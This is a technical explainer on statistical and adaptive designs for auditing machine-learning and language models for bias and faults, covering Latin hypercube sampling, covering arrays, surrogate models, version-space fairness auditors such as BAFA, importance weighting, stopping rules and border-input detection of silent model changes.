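### Main effects and interactions

The size of the gain depends on how the inputs combine. Koehler and Owen present a result by the statistician Michael Stein that splits the output into an overall mean, a separate contribution from each input, and a remainder:

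$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_j(x^j) + e(x)$$

The main effect $\alpha_j$ describes how the average output changes with input *j* when all the others vary freely. The remainder *e* contains the interactions. With *n* independent random probes, the variance of the estimated mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{p}\int \alpha_j^2 + \int e^2\right)$$

With a Latin hypercube sample, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\int e^2 + o\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

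The last term is an error that shrinks faster than 1/*n*. The main effects drop out of the leading term because every Latin hypercube sample contains low, middle and high values of each input in the right proportions. This prevents the sample from including too many rich applicants by chance, which can happen with random sampling.

The error variance falls about tenfold if main effects account for 90% of the variance in the output, but the design offers no gain over random sampling if they account for none of it. Suppose half of all applicants have each of two attributes, independently, and a model rejects everyone who has exactly one of them. It rejects half of those with the first attribute and half of those without it, and the same is true of the second. Neither attribute has a main effect, so all the variance comes from their interaction. An auditor who compared the groups one attribute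 at a time would also find equal rejection rates, even though the model's decisions depend entirely on these attributes.

McKay and colleagues proved that a Latin hypercube estimate of the mean is at least as precise as a random one if raising any given input never increases the output in some cases and decreases it in others. A model that never penalises higher income satisfies this condition for income. The model that rejects people with exactly one of two attributes violates it, because gaining one attribute helps applicants who have the other and hurts those who don't.

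Most discrimination that depends on combinations falls between these extremes. A simpler version of the loan model might wrongly reject every self-employed applicant under 25 and nobody else. If 10% of applicants are under 25 and, independently, 20% are self-employed, then 2% are both. Main effects account for about 27% of the variance in this case, and a Latin hypercube sample removes only that part. A sample of 100 always includes ten applicants under 25 and twenty self-employed ones, but it pairs age with employment status at random. The chance that no probe is both under 25 and self-employed is 9.5%, not much better than the 13.3% for 100 random probes. An auditor looking for this kind of fault needs a design that balances pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

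### Orthogonal and covering arrays

Orthogonal arrays provide that balance. An array has strength *t* if, for any *t* of its inputs, every combination of their values occurs equally often. Suppose the loan auditor divides age into ten equally likely bands and employment into ten equally common types, two of which are kinds of self-employment. An array of strength 2 with 100 probes contains each pairing of age band and employment type exactly once, so it always includes two young self-employed applicants.

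Koehler and Owen report that, for a randomised array of strength *t*, main effects and interactions among up to *t* inputs do not contribute to the leading term of the error variance. An array of strength 2 is enough for the model that rejects people with exactly one of two attributes, but it can still miss a rule that depends on three attributes. Some designs combine the two kinds of balance. With 25 probes and five inputs, one such design places one probe in each of 25 intervals for every input, and one in each of 25 squares for every pair of inputs.

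An array that gives the right average can still suggest the wrong cause. The smallest array of strength 2 for three yes-or-no attributes has four probes:

| Probe | Under 25 | Self-employed | Rents a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain each of the four combinations once. Suppose the model rejects applicants who are either under 25 or self-employed but not both. It rejects probes 2 and 3, which gives a rejection rate of one half, the correct figure if each attribute is independently present in half of all applicants. But probes 2 and 3 are also the only two renters, so the auditor could conclude that the model discriminates against renters. Statisticians call such effects aliased, and *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) describes how to work out in advance which effects a given array will alias.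 Testing all eight combinations would let the auditor tell the two explanations apart.

Software testers usually want to trigger a fault rather than estimate an average, so they can use covering arrays, in which each combination of values for any *t* factors has to appear at least once, but not necessarily equally often. For ten yes-or-no factors, six probes are enough to cover every pair of values, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. All the factors are off in the first probe, and each factor is on in a different three of the other five. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so any two factors are on together in at least one probe. Because the sets differ, each factor is also on in at least one probe where the other is off.

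The six probes will expose any fault that depends on at most two of the ten factors, as long as the system always gives the same answer to the same input. They provide very little information about how common the fault is. The savings are smaller when the factors have more values. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with nine tests for four settings. Two of the settings have three possible values and two have two, so there are up to 36 combinations. Higher strengths require more probes but catch faults that depend on more factors. According to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025), empirical studies suggest that strengths of four to six come close to exhaustive testing for some software.

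### Distance-based designs and surrogates

Another reason to spread out probes is to map a system's behaviour. The auditor has to guess the system's answers to inputs she did not send, and her guesses are likely to be worse far from any probe. Koehler and Owen illustrate two ways to control these distances with petrol stations. The company wants no customer to live far from a station, so it uses a minimax design, which minimises the greatest distance from any point to the nearest station. The franchise owners want to avoid competing with one another, so they use a maximin design, which maximises the smallest distance between two stations.

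With few probes, minimax designs tend to place them in the interior of the input space, while maximin designs tend to place them towards its edges. For six probes in a square with sides of length 1, the best minimax design leaves no point more than 0.318 from a probe. A maximin audit of the loan model would include many extreme applicants, such as very young people with very high incomes. Both designs also require a measure of distance, and it is not obvious how many years of age are equivalent to a change of job.

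Statisticians often add a distance criterion to Latin hypercube sampling, because an unlucky shuffle can leave large holes in the input space. Koehler and Owen note that even a Latin hypercube sample with completely uncorrelated inputs can form a diamond that misses the centre and corners of the space. To avoid this, a designer can choose the Latin hypercube sample whose closest two points are farthest apart.

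Once the answers are in, a surrogate can fill in the gaps. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, treat the unknown function as if it were drawn from a random process, which yields both predictions and estimates of their uncertainty. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, in which the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution and are more strongly correlated the closer the inputs are. A common formula for the correlation at distance *d* is $\exp(-\theta d^2)$, where a larger θ means that the output can change over shorter distances. In the simplest version, the prediction for a new input $x_0$ is

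$$\hat{y}(x_0) = \hat{\beta} + r_0^{\top} R^{-1}(y - \hat{\beta}\mathbf{1})$$

In this formula, *y* is the list of answers to the probes, and $\hat{\beta}$ is a weighted average of those answers. *R* contains the correlations between the probes, and $r_0$ contains the correlations between the new input and each probe. The surrogate starts from the average and adjusts it towards the answers to nearby probes. It reproduces the answer exactly at each probe and returns to the average far from all of them, where its margin of error is wide.

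Koehler and Owen illustrate this with probes at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and answers of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. With θ = 20, the surrogate passes through these answers and returns to 0.524 far from the probes. With θ = 2, the average becomes 1.3 and the predictions outside the probed range rise above all three answers. The map therefore depends on both the probes and how smooth the auditor assumes the system to be. A loan model with a sharp cut-off at 25 would violate that assumption at the cut-off, where accuracy matters most. The computation can also become a burden, because with the standard method it grows with the cube of the number of probes, so using 24 times as many takes nearly 14,000 times as much computation.

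A surrogate also offers a more direct way to choose probes. Before sending any, the auditor can calculate how large its squared error is likely to be at each input, and then look for the design that minimises the average:

$$\int \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}(x) - f(x))^2\right] dF(x)$$

The distribution *F* specifies where accuracy matters. A uniform *F* weights all parts of the input space equally, while setting *F* equal to *P* gives more weight to inputs that are common in real use. An auditor worried about a small group can give that group extra weight.

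In simulations in *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Leatherman, Dean and Santner, 2014), designs that minimised the average error produced better predictions than designs that only spread out the points. The average was weighted across different assumptions about how quickly the output changes with each input, but it treated all regions of the input space equally.

### Impossible people and too many dimensions

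McKay and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the inputs and that the inputs are independent. If an outsider who does not know this distribution divides income into bands of equal width instead of equal probability, millionaires may make up half the sample.

Sampling inputs independently is a problem even when the auditor knows each input's exact distribution. Suppose that applicants' ages are spread evenly from 18 to 68 and their work experience evenly from 0 to 50 years, and that nobody starts work before 18. If a Latin hypercube sample shuffles the two separately, on average half its probes will describe applicants with more experience than their age allows. The model will still return answers for these probes, but they have no bearing on how it treats real applicants.

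Discarding the impossible probes leaves gaps in some intervals, so the sample loses the balance that made it precise. *The Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Santner, Williams and Notz, 2014) includes a section on distance-based designs for spaces that are not rectangular. Such designs could exclude impossible combinations from the start. If an auditor has access to real records, it is simpler to select a well-spread subset of them, so that every probe is at least a possible applicant.

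Auditors sometimes choose probes that break a correlation found in real records. If most nurses in the records are women, a comparison of real applicants cannot easily separate the effect of sex from that of occupation. Using equal numbers of male and female nurses as probes makes the two effects easier to separate, and each probe still describes a plausible person. But the average result across these probes does not describe the actual applicants unless the auditor reweights it.

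Spread-out probes can still miss a fault that depends on many inputs. Suppose a system has ten independent inputs and fails only when each lies in a particular half of its range. The fault fills 1/1,024 of the space, and 100 random probes have about a 9% chance of hitting it. A Latin hypercube sample of the same size has the same expected number of hits, about 0.1. If the fault depends on only two of the ten inputs, it fills a quarter of the space, and either method will almost certainly find it. A modest number of probes can therefore be enough for a system with hundreds of inputs if its faults depend on few of them, but the auditor rarely knows in advance whether they do.

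### Prompts built from factors

Text has no natural axes along which to spread probes, but an auditor can create some by building prompts from interchangeable parts. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) adds a sentence to each prompt that describes the user as younger or older, male or female, and born in the United States or an immigrant. These three factors give eight versions of every prompt, few enough to test them all (a full factorial design).

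Designs that spread probes over the input space can show whether attributes interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which models gave the least advantageous advice to Black women across 42 prompt templates. That result alone does not establish an interaction. If a model took 3 points off for a Black person's name and 2 for a woman's, Black women would lose 5 points and fare worst even though the two effects only add up. To detect an interaction, the auditor has to check whether the gap between women and men is different for Black people than for white people.

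The result also depends on how the prompt expresses each factor. The same paper reports on a study of 14.8 million prompts, which found that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. An audit that uses a balanced set of names may therefore miss bias that prompts written in a dialect would reveal.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested how much a spread of prompts improves an estimate of bias. They presented 200 statements about stereotypes to eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For the comparison they used 360 templates covering 18 conditions, which varied the task, the perspective, the role assigned to the model or the sentiment of the prompt. They treated each model's average over all of these as its correct bias score. They then simulated audits limited to 200 responses per model by drawing from the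 recorded answers 10,000 times.

| How the audit spends 200 responses | Average error in bias score | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random template and statement each time | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Even spread over 18 conditions | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

With one template, the auditor samples 200 statements but only one way of asking about them, so the effect of that template never averages out. Drawing templates at random solves most of the problem. Balancing the conditions reduced the error only slightly further and did not improve the ranking of the models. Gan and colleagues gave all 18 conditions equal weight, so the score they treat as correct is an average over the benchmark, not an estimate of bias in real use.

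Their main set of templates also changed only one factor at a time from a neutral baseline, so it could not identify interactions. In a separate experiment on seven models, they crossed four factors in all 24 combinations. The largest two-factor interaction, between task and sentiment, accounted for about 4.7% of the variance.

The classical designs also assume that the same input always produces the same output, which is not true of language models. Santner and colleagues point out that repeating a run of a deterministic program is useless. When Gan and colleagues sent the same prompt three times, the chosen answer changed for 6.3% of the model-statement pairs they tested. No arrangement of inputs can remove this noise. If the noise contributes as much variance as the inputs do, a Latin hypercube sample that would otherwise reduce the error variance by a factor of 10 reduces it by a factor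 of only 1.8.

Long prompts call for designs that include only a few components at a time. In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) studied which of 15 common instructions, such as "Think through this step by step", affect how well Llama 3.1 8B solves school mathematics problems. With three instructions per prompt, there are 455 possible prompts, of which they tested 21 for each design. Their designs use every instruction about equally often and make each pair of instructions appear together as close to equally often as possible.

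Two versions of the balanced design, tuned in advance with simulations and a small pilot, identified three and four influential instructions that two statistical analyses agreed on. A third tuned version identified none, while a random design and the untuned balanced design each identified one. The benefit was clearer in precision. The least certain estimate had a standard error 2.87 times that of the most certain in the random design, but at most 1.37 times in the tuned designs. The experiment measured accuracy, but the same design could show which parts of a prompt make a model break a rule. It could not reveal most interactions, because 21 prompts with three instructions each contain only 63 pairs of instructions, and 105 pairs are possible.

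Wan and Wang could test covering arrays directly in their experiment with altered photographs and questions, because they already knew the answers to all 400 combinations. They measured the share of vulnerable questions that an auditor would find with 25 combined probes per question. With random selection, the share was 43% to 44% for the two Qwen models. It was 53% to 57% with arrays that covered every pair of values across four factors (the type and strength of the change to the photograph, and the same for the question). Trying the strongest changes first raised it to 65% to 68%, higher than with any of the 64 covering arrays they constructed. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four factors, so covering every pair did not guarantee reaching them.

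Of the questions that survived all 25 combinations of maximum-strength changes, 11% to 14% failed under some other combination. Wan and Wang got the best results when they ranked combinations by how often they had caused failures in earlier audits of the other three models, which used different photographs. The first 25 combinations on that list exposed about 80% of the vulnerable questions. The first ten exposed about 70%, compared with about 30% for ten maximum-strength combinations.

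Previous failures are not always a good guide to which probes to try next. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also assembled prompts from components and used an automatic signal of likely errors to decide which to try. With the same budget, this method did not find more confirmed errors than choosing the components uniformly at random.

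## Adaptive audits that choose each probe from earlier answers

An auditor who chooses each probe based on earlier answers can sometimes use far fewer probes than the classical designs, which fix every probe in advance. Suppose a loan model approves everyone whose income is above a certain cut-off and rejects everyone else, and the auditor knows the distribution of applicants' incomes. She first tries the median income. If the model approves, the cut-off must be lower, so she tries the 25th percentile next, and she keeps halving the remaining range. Ten probes give her the approval rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. With randomly chosen applicants, she would need about 250,000 probes to get a standard error that small.

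Few systems follow such a simple rule, so most adaptive audits use a loop:

1. Send a few starting probes, spread over the groups of interest.
2. Fit a surrogate to the answers.
3. Use the surrogate to score candidate probes, usually from a pool of real or realistic inputs.
4. Send the candidates with the highest scores, or draw candidates at random with higher scores more likely.
5. Refit the surrogate and repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the query budget runs out.

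### Choosing the next probe

The audit's purpose determines how to score candidate probes. Suppose two surrogate models fit the answers so far equally well, and each predicts how likely the system is to wrongly reject each of three applicants.

| Applicant | Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Rule that selects this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Greatest uncertainty |
| B | 90% | 90% | Most extreme value |
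| C | 10% | 70% | Greatest disagreement |

An auditor who seeks uncertainty averages the two predictions to get *p* and picks A, which has the highest value of *p*(1 − *p*) at 0.25, compared with 0.24 for C and 0.09 for B. An auditor who seeks extreme values picks B, where both surrogates predict a wrong rejection. This approach suits an auditor who is looking for failures, and it usually adds a bonus for uncertainty so that the search also visits regions with little data. An auditor who seeks disagreement picks C, because the answer is likely to count against one of the surrogates, while the answers for A and B can't distinguish between them.

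Choosing probes by disagreement is not always best, even though the auditor learns most about the system that way. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) estimated the average loss of image classifiers, a measure of how wrong their predictions are. Choosing probes by plain uncertainty gave more accurate estimates than choosing them by mutual information, a popular score for how much an answer would improve the surrogate. Mutual information leaves out noise that no further data could remove, but that noise still causes errors, and an error rate has to include them.

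### Keeping every model that fits the answers

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) worked out what an auditor can achieve if she knows the general form of the model and the distribution of applicants. Their method tracks the version space, the set of models of that form that agree with every answer so far.

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into eight credit-score bands and approves everyone in or above a certain band. The auditor knows how many men and women are in each band, so she can calculate the difference between men's and women's approval rates for each possible cut-off.

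| Lowest band approved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 2 |

She wants to estimate the difference to within one point. She sends an applicant from band 4, whom the model rejects, so the cut-off is 5, 6, 7 or 8. She then sends an applicant from band 6, whom the model approves, so the cut-off must be 5 or 6 and the difference 14 or 13 points. She reports 13.5, which is off by at most half a point, so she doesn't need to find out which of the two cut-offs the lender uses.

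In general, the auditor can stop once the largest and smallest values of the fairness metric in the version space *V* are no more than 2ε apart (Yan and Zhang call this distance the μ-diameter). The midpoint is then within ε of the truth. To decide what to send until then, she considers how many more probes she might need in the worst case:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{diam}_\mu(V) \le 2\varepsilon \\ 1 + \min_x \max_y \mathrm{Cost}(V_x^y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

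Here $V_x^y$ is the part of the version space that remains if probe *x* gets answer *y*. The auditor picks the probe that leaves her the least work if it gets the less helpful answer. In the example, she never needs more than three probes.

Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method needs fewer probes in the worst case than this one. They also prove that even approximating that minimum number is computationally intractable in general, so they offer a practical alternative. A learning algorithm proposes a model that might be the audited one. The auditor then picks a small set of probes that would be enough to determine the metric if the audited model answered them as the proposed model does. If the answers match, the audit ends. Otherwise, the learning algorithm uses the mismatch to propose a better model.

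A version-space audit also protects against a company that changes its model after the audit, because any replacement of the same form that still gives the recorded answers has nearly the same fairness metric. Random sampling lacks this protection. If an auditor checks a random 100 of the 200 people in a group, her estimate may be accurate at the time, but a company with a flexible enough model could later change its decisions on the other 100, moving the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any recorded answer. However, if the model could treat each person differently, a version-space audit has to query a large share of the population to provide this protection.

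How many probes an adaptive audit saves depends on how simple the model is. For linear models with *d* features and normally distributed applicants, the minimum number of probes needed is roughly the smaller of *d* and 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 20 features and a margin of 2 points, those figures are 20 and 2,500. But for model classes whose complexity is much greater than 1/ε², random sampling is sometimes already close to the best method. A large language model is far more complex than that, so the theory doesn't guarantee that an adaptive audit of one will need fewer probes than random sampling.

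### BAFA

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried the approach on language models anyway. Their method, the Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), estimates a difference in ranking quality between two groups. Ranking quality here is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a toxic comment, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The auditor needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, and then proceeds as follows:

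1. She sends one text for each combination of group and label and records the model's scores.
2. She trains two copies of BERT, a small language model, to reproduce all the recorded scores to within 0.01. She trains one copy to make the AUC difference as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. The two resulting AUC differences form an interval, and its midpoint is her estimate. If half the interval's width is within her tolerance, she stops.
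4. Otherwise she scores a selection of unused texts by how far apart the two copies' predictions are. She raises the scores of texts from combinations of group and label that are under-represented so far.
5. She sends the 16 texts with the highest scores and returns to step 2.

The two BERT copies stand in for the version space, which would be impossible to list. A variant of BAFA also predicts how much each text would narrow the interval and favours texts with high predictions, with a bonus for uncertainty.

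Hartmann and colleagues ran two case studies, each with a pool of about 50,000 texts. The first used CivilComments, a set of comments from news sites, to audit a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately biased by training it on wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups. Its true AUC difference was about 0.14. The second used Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies from which GPT-4.1 mini judged people's occupations. They compared how well the model ranked professors among men and among women, and the true difference was only 0.02 to 0.045.

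The two main baselines were stratified sampling, which draws texts at random while keeping the mix of groups representative, and power sampling, which favours texts that the audited model scores close to 50%. They also ran BAFA's estimator on stratified samples to separate its effect from that of adaptive selection. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error over 20 runs first fell below a threshold.

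| Data and error threshold | BAFA | BAFA's estimator on stratified samples | Stratified sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 | 8,436 |
| CivilComments, 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 | 932 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 | 5,396 |
| Bias in Bios, 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 | 356 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling in the top row. Most of that gain came from the estimator, which alone reduced the number of queries by a factor of 13, while choosing probes adaptively reduced it by a further factor of 3.2. The 41-fold ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The variant that favours high predictions needed 256 queries.

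On Bias in Bios, however, BAFA did worse than the baselines for the first 100 to 120 queries. After 100, its average error was 0.098, compared with 0.058 for stratified sampling. Reporting no difference without sending any queries would have given a smaller error than either, because the true difference was at most 0.045. That estimate would also have met the 0.05 threshold, so meeting it shows little about a method in this case study. A simpler adaptive method, which searched over numerical representations of the texts without BAFA's intervals, needed more queries than BAFA to reach an error of 0.02 but had a lower error after 1,000 queries (0.012 against 0.018).

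BAFA's intervals were also much less reliable on Bias in Bios, where they contained the true difference in only 33% of rounds (37% for the variant), compared with 95% on CivilComments. Hartmann and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between BERT and GPT-4.1 mini. The intervals usually missed by a small amount, but the true difference was also small.

The figure of 144 queries depends on knowing the true value, because the researchers counted queries until the estimate came close to it instead of using the stopping rule in step 3. In their tuning runs, BAFA's interval was still 0.16 to 0.18 wide on average at the end, much too wide for a tolerance of 0.02. An auditor who waited for the interval to narrow enough would often have needed far more than 144 queries.

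BAFA also requires a lot of computation, between 17 and 40 seconds per query on a modern graphics processor, mostly to retrain the two surrogates. That is worthwhile when a company limits queries or charges heavily for them. If queries cost a fraction of a cent, an auditor might do better to send several thousand instead.

### Unknown model classes and many groups

As BERT's failure to imitate GPT-4.1 mini illustrates, the version space is informative only if it contains the audited model or something close to it. In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025) avoid assuming a model class. They write a yes-or-no model as a weighted sum of simple functions, each depending on one subset of the inputs. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, these functions are products of inputs. The model that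 rejects people with exactly one of two attributes is then $x_1 x_2$, where −1 means rejection, so all of its weight is on the pair and none on either attribute alone.

Twenty attributes have more than a million subsets, too many to check individually. The Active Fourier Auditor starts with all of them in one bucket and splits it according to whether a subset contains the first attribute. It uses the model's answers to estimate the sum of the squared weights in each half, discards any half whose sum is below a threshold, and splits the rest by the next attribute. The squared weights of all subsets add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.1, at most about ten buckets remain after each round. The remaining weights are enough to estimate how the model treats different groups and how often small changes to an input alter its decision.

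In tests on three datasets and three types of model, this method estimated the gap between groups' rates more accurately than uniform sampling in all nine combinations. The gain ranged from large (an error of 0.006 instead of 0.077 for a logistic regression on data about criminal defendants) to slight (0.120 instead of 0.127 for a random forest on drug use). Yan and Zhang's approach needs a finite list of candidate models, and Ajarra and colleagues could run it on only one of the nine combinations, where its error was 0.312. Their guarantee for group fairness still requires on the order of 1/ε² probes, the same as random sampling, while the guarantee for robustness to small changes in the input requires only on the order of 1/ε.

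Comparing many groups takes still more queries, since ten groups form 45 pairs. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, estimate the largest difference between any two groups and record which group it favours. Their "bias probe" is a learned function that compares how a model treats members of different groups, not an input sent to the model. Their auditor, ALeBi, learns these comparisons without reconstructing the model and can identify the regions of the input space where the disparities are largest.

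They prove that ALeBi needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries, where *D* measures the complexity of the possible comparisons and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a margin of 2 points, 1/ε is 50 and 1/ε² is 2,500. Leaving constants aside, the bound is therefore lower than for random sampling only while *D* is below about 50. They also prove a lower limit, which depends on how many comparisons a model could change one at a time without affecting the others. Each comparison that can change independently is one more that the auditor has to check.

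In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, accurate fairness estimates were still compatible with several different underlying models, which may reassure companies that fear an adaptive auditor will learn enough to copy their model. They also describe a version of their audit for dishonest companies, which tolerates false answers as long as the chance that each comparison is false stays below one half.

### Correcting the average

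Adaptively chosen probes are not a sample from *P*. If the auditor keeps sending applicants whom the surrogate marks as likely errors, the plain average of her results overstates the error rate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. Suppose the auditor draws *M* probes from a pool of *N* inputs without repeating any, and $q_m$ is the probability with which she chose the *m*th probe, given those already sent. The estimate is

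$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m h_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $h_m$ is the score for that probe and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability that a uniform choice among the unsent inputs would have given it. If she chooses uniformly, every weight is 1. Ordinary importance weights would not be enough, because an input that she has already sent can't come up again, which changes the probabilities at each step.

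A pool of four loan files shows how the weights work. The model wrongly rejects file A and handles B, C and D correctly, so the true error rate is 25%. The auditor can send two files. Her surrogate marks A as suspicious, so she gives it a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and gives the others 1/6 each. After the first draw, she keeps the remaining files in the same proportions. If A comes first, its weight is

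$$v_1 = 1 + \left(\frac{1/4}{1/2} - 1\right) \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If another file comes first, A has a probability of 3/5 on the second draw and a weight of 5/9. The correctly handled files have scores of 0, so their weights don't matter.

| When A is drawn | Chance | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Not at all | 20% | 0% | 0% |
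| **Average over all audits** | | **40%** | **25%** |

The weighted estimate is right on average, while the plain average is 15 points too high. The weighted estimate is also more precise, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, compared with 25 points for two files drawn uniformly. Ideally, the auditor would choose each file with probability proportional to its true score, though this would require knowing the scores in advance. She would then always draw A, give it a weight of 1/4, and get exactly 25% from a single probe.

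Kossen and colleagues used these weights to test image classifiers when correct labels were scarce. They sampled images in proportion to the loss that a surrogate predicted. With a good surrogate, they needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes. Labels are often scarce in chatbot audits too, because people have to judge every answer.

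The overlap condition applies here too, so every input in the pool needs some chance of selection. The auditor also has to record the selection probabilities as she goes. BAFA always sends the 16 highest-scoring texts, which gives all other texts a probability of zero, so no weighting can recover their contribution. It relies on its surrogates to account for those texts instead. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an auditor using such a rule pick uniformly at random with a small probability and otherwise follow the rule. If she picks at random a tenth of the time, no weight can exceed 10.

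Even a correctly calculated estimate applies only to the pool. If the pool consists of CivilComments texts, the estimate describes those comments and not what people post on another site this year.

### Faults that the surrogate does not predict

The weights keep an estimate unbiased when the surrogate is wrong, but they can't make it precise. Suppose the auditor's surrogate marks file B as suspicious instead of A, so B gets the probability of 1/2. The weighted estimate still averages 25%, but its standard deviation rises to 31.5 points, worse than with random sampling. In 60% of audits she never sends A and reports an error rate of zero.

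Kossen and colleagues saw this happen with a neural network they had trained on only 250 images of clothing. When they used the network's own uncertainty to choose test images, the estimates were worse than with uniform sampling. The network's uncertainty was low on some of its worst mistakes, so the rule rarely chose them. The best surrogate they tried on this task was a random forest, a quite different type of model that needs less compute. It had to make different mistakes from the network, but it did not have to be more accurate. They also gave every image a minimum probability of selection, which prevents extreme weights when the surrogate is badly wrong.

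An auditor who chooses every probe on the assumption that her surrogate is right may never discover that it is wrong. Suppose the loan model from the start of this section approves everyone above the 40th percentile of income, except that a programming error makes it reject everyone between the 80th and 85th. The auditor assumes a single cut-off. She tries the 50th percentile (approved), the 25th (rejected), the 37.5th (rejected) and the 43.75th (approved). All her later probes fall between the last two, and she reports an approval rate of 60%, give or take a tenth of a point. The true rate is 55%, but she never probes between the 80th and 85th percentiles, so she gets no evidence against her assumption.

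Testing a thousand random applicants would have given her an estimate of about 55%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If she had only wanted to check her assumption, 60 random applicants would have had a 95% chance of including someone in the faulty range.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

An adaptive auditor also decides when to stop, and that decision can distort the result even if every probe is random. Suppose a model fails on half of all inputs. An auditor stops after one probe if the model passes, and otherwise sends one more. Half the time she reports a failure rate of 0%, a quarter of the time 50%, and a quarter of the time 100%. The rates she reports average 37.5%, below the true 50%, because she collects more data only when the first result is bad.

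Repeated checks also raise the chance that a confidence interval misses the true value. A 95% interval misses it in 5% of audits if the auditor calculates the interval once, after a number of probes fixed in advance. If she calculates one interval after 1,000 probes and another after 2,000, at least one misses in about 8% of audits. This would be 9.75% if the intervals shared no data. With ten such checks, at least one interval misses in about 19% of audits.

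This matters most when the auditor is waiting for a particular result. Suppose a regulator allows an error rate of 5% and the model's true rate is exactly 5%. An auditor who checks after every 1,000 probes, up to 10,000, and stops as soon as the interval excludes 5% will wrongly report a clear pass or violation about 19% of the time, even though each 95% interval is calculated correctly.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of probes in advance. An auditor who wants to check ten times can use a 99.5% interval at each check, which keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value below 5% but makes the intervals about 43% wider. Another option is to use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the auditor checks.

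A version-space interval does not have this problem if its assumptions are true. It excludes only models that contradict a recorded answer, so the auditor can stop whenever she likes. But if the surrogates are unsuitable, as on Bias in Bios, the interval can be narrow but wrong, and a rule that stops the audit once the interval is narrow enough will stop it too early.

### Telling two systems apart

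Some auditors only want to know whether a model has changed, and they can find out without estimating an error rate. Companies sometimes change a model without announcing it, or without noticing. Chauvin and colleagues report that in 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded the answers to as many as 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and that nobody detected the faults for weeks. They look for such changes with border inputs, which are prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied.

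A short calculation shows why ties are so sensitive. If two tokens have scores that differ by Δ, and *T* is the temperature, the model chooses the higher-scoring token with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01, and the auditor samples at a temperature of 0.01. On an ordinary prompt where that token already leads by 1, the model picks it almost every time, both before and after the update. On a prompt where the token exactly ties with one other, its probability jumps from 50% to 73%. This jump depends on the low temperature, since at a temperature of 1 the same update would only move the probability from 50% to 50.25%. The auditor would need about 40,000 calls for that smaller shift to equal one standard error, compared with about five for the jump to 73%.

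The auditor records which tokens the model returns for each border input, and later resends the same prompts to test whether the answers still follow the same pattern. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. For most of the commercial services they tested, finding the border inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests.

A changed pattern can result from fine-tuning, but also from a new graphics processor or a different compiler, and neither the size nor the direction of the change indicates whether the model now fails more often. *Model Equality Testing*, the two-sample method from 2024 published at ICLR in 2025, comes somewhat closer to real use because it compares longer answers over a distribution of prompts that the auditor chooses. If she draws those prompts from *P*, users could encounter the differences she detects. The method needs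 many more queries, however, which makes constant monitoring expensive.

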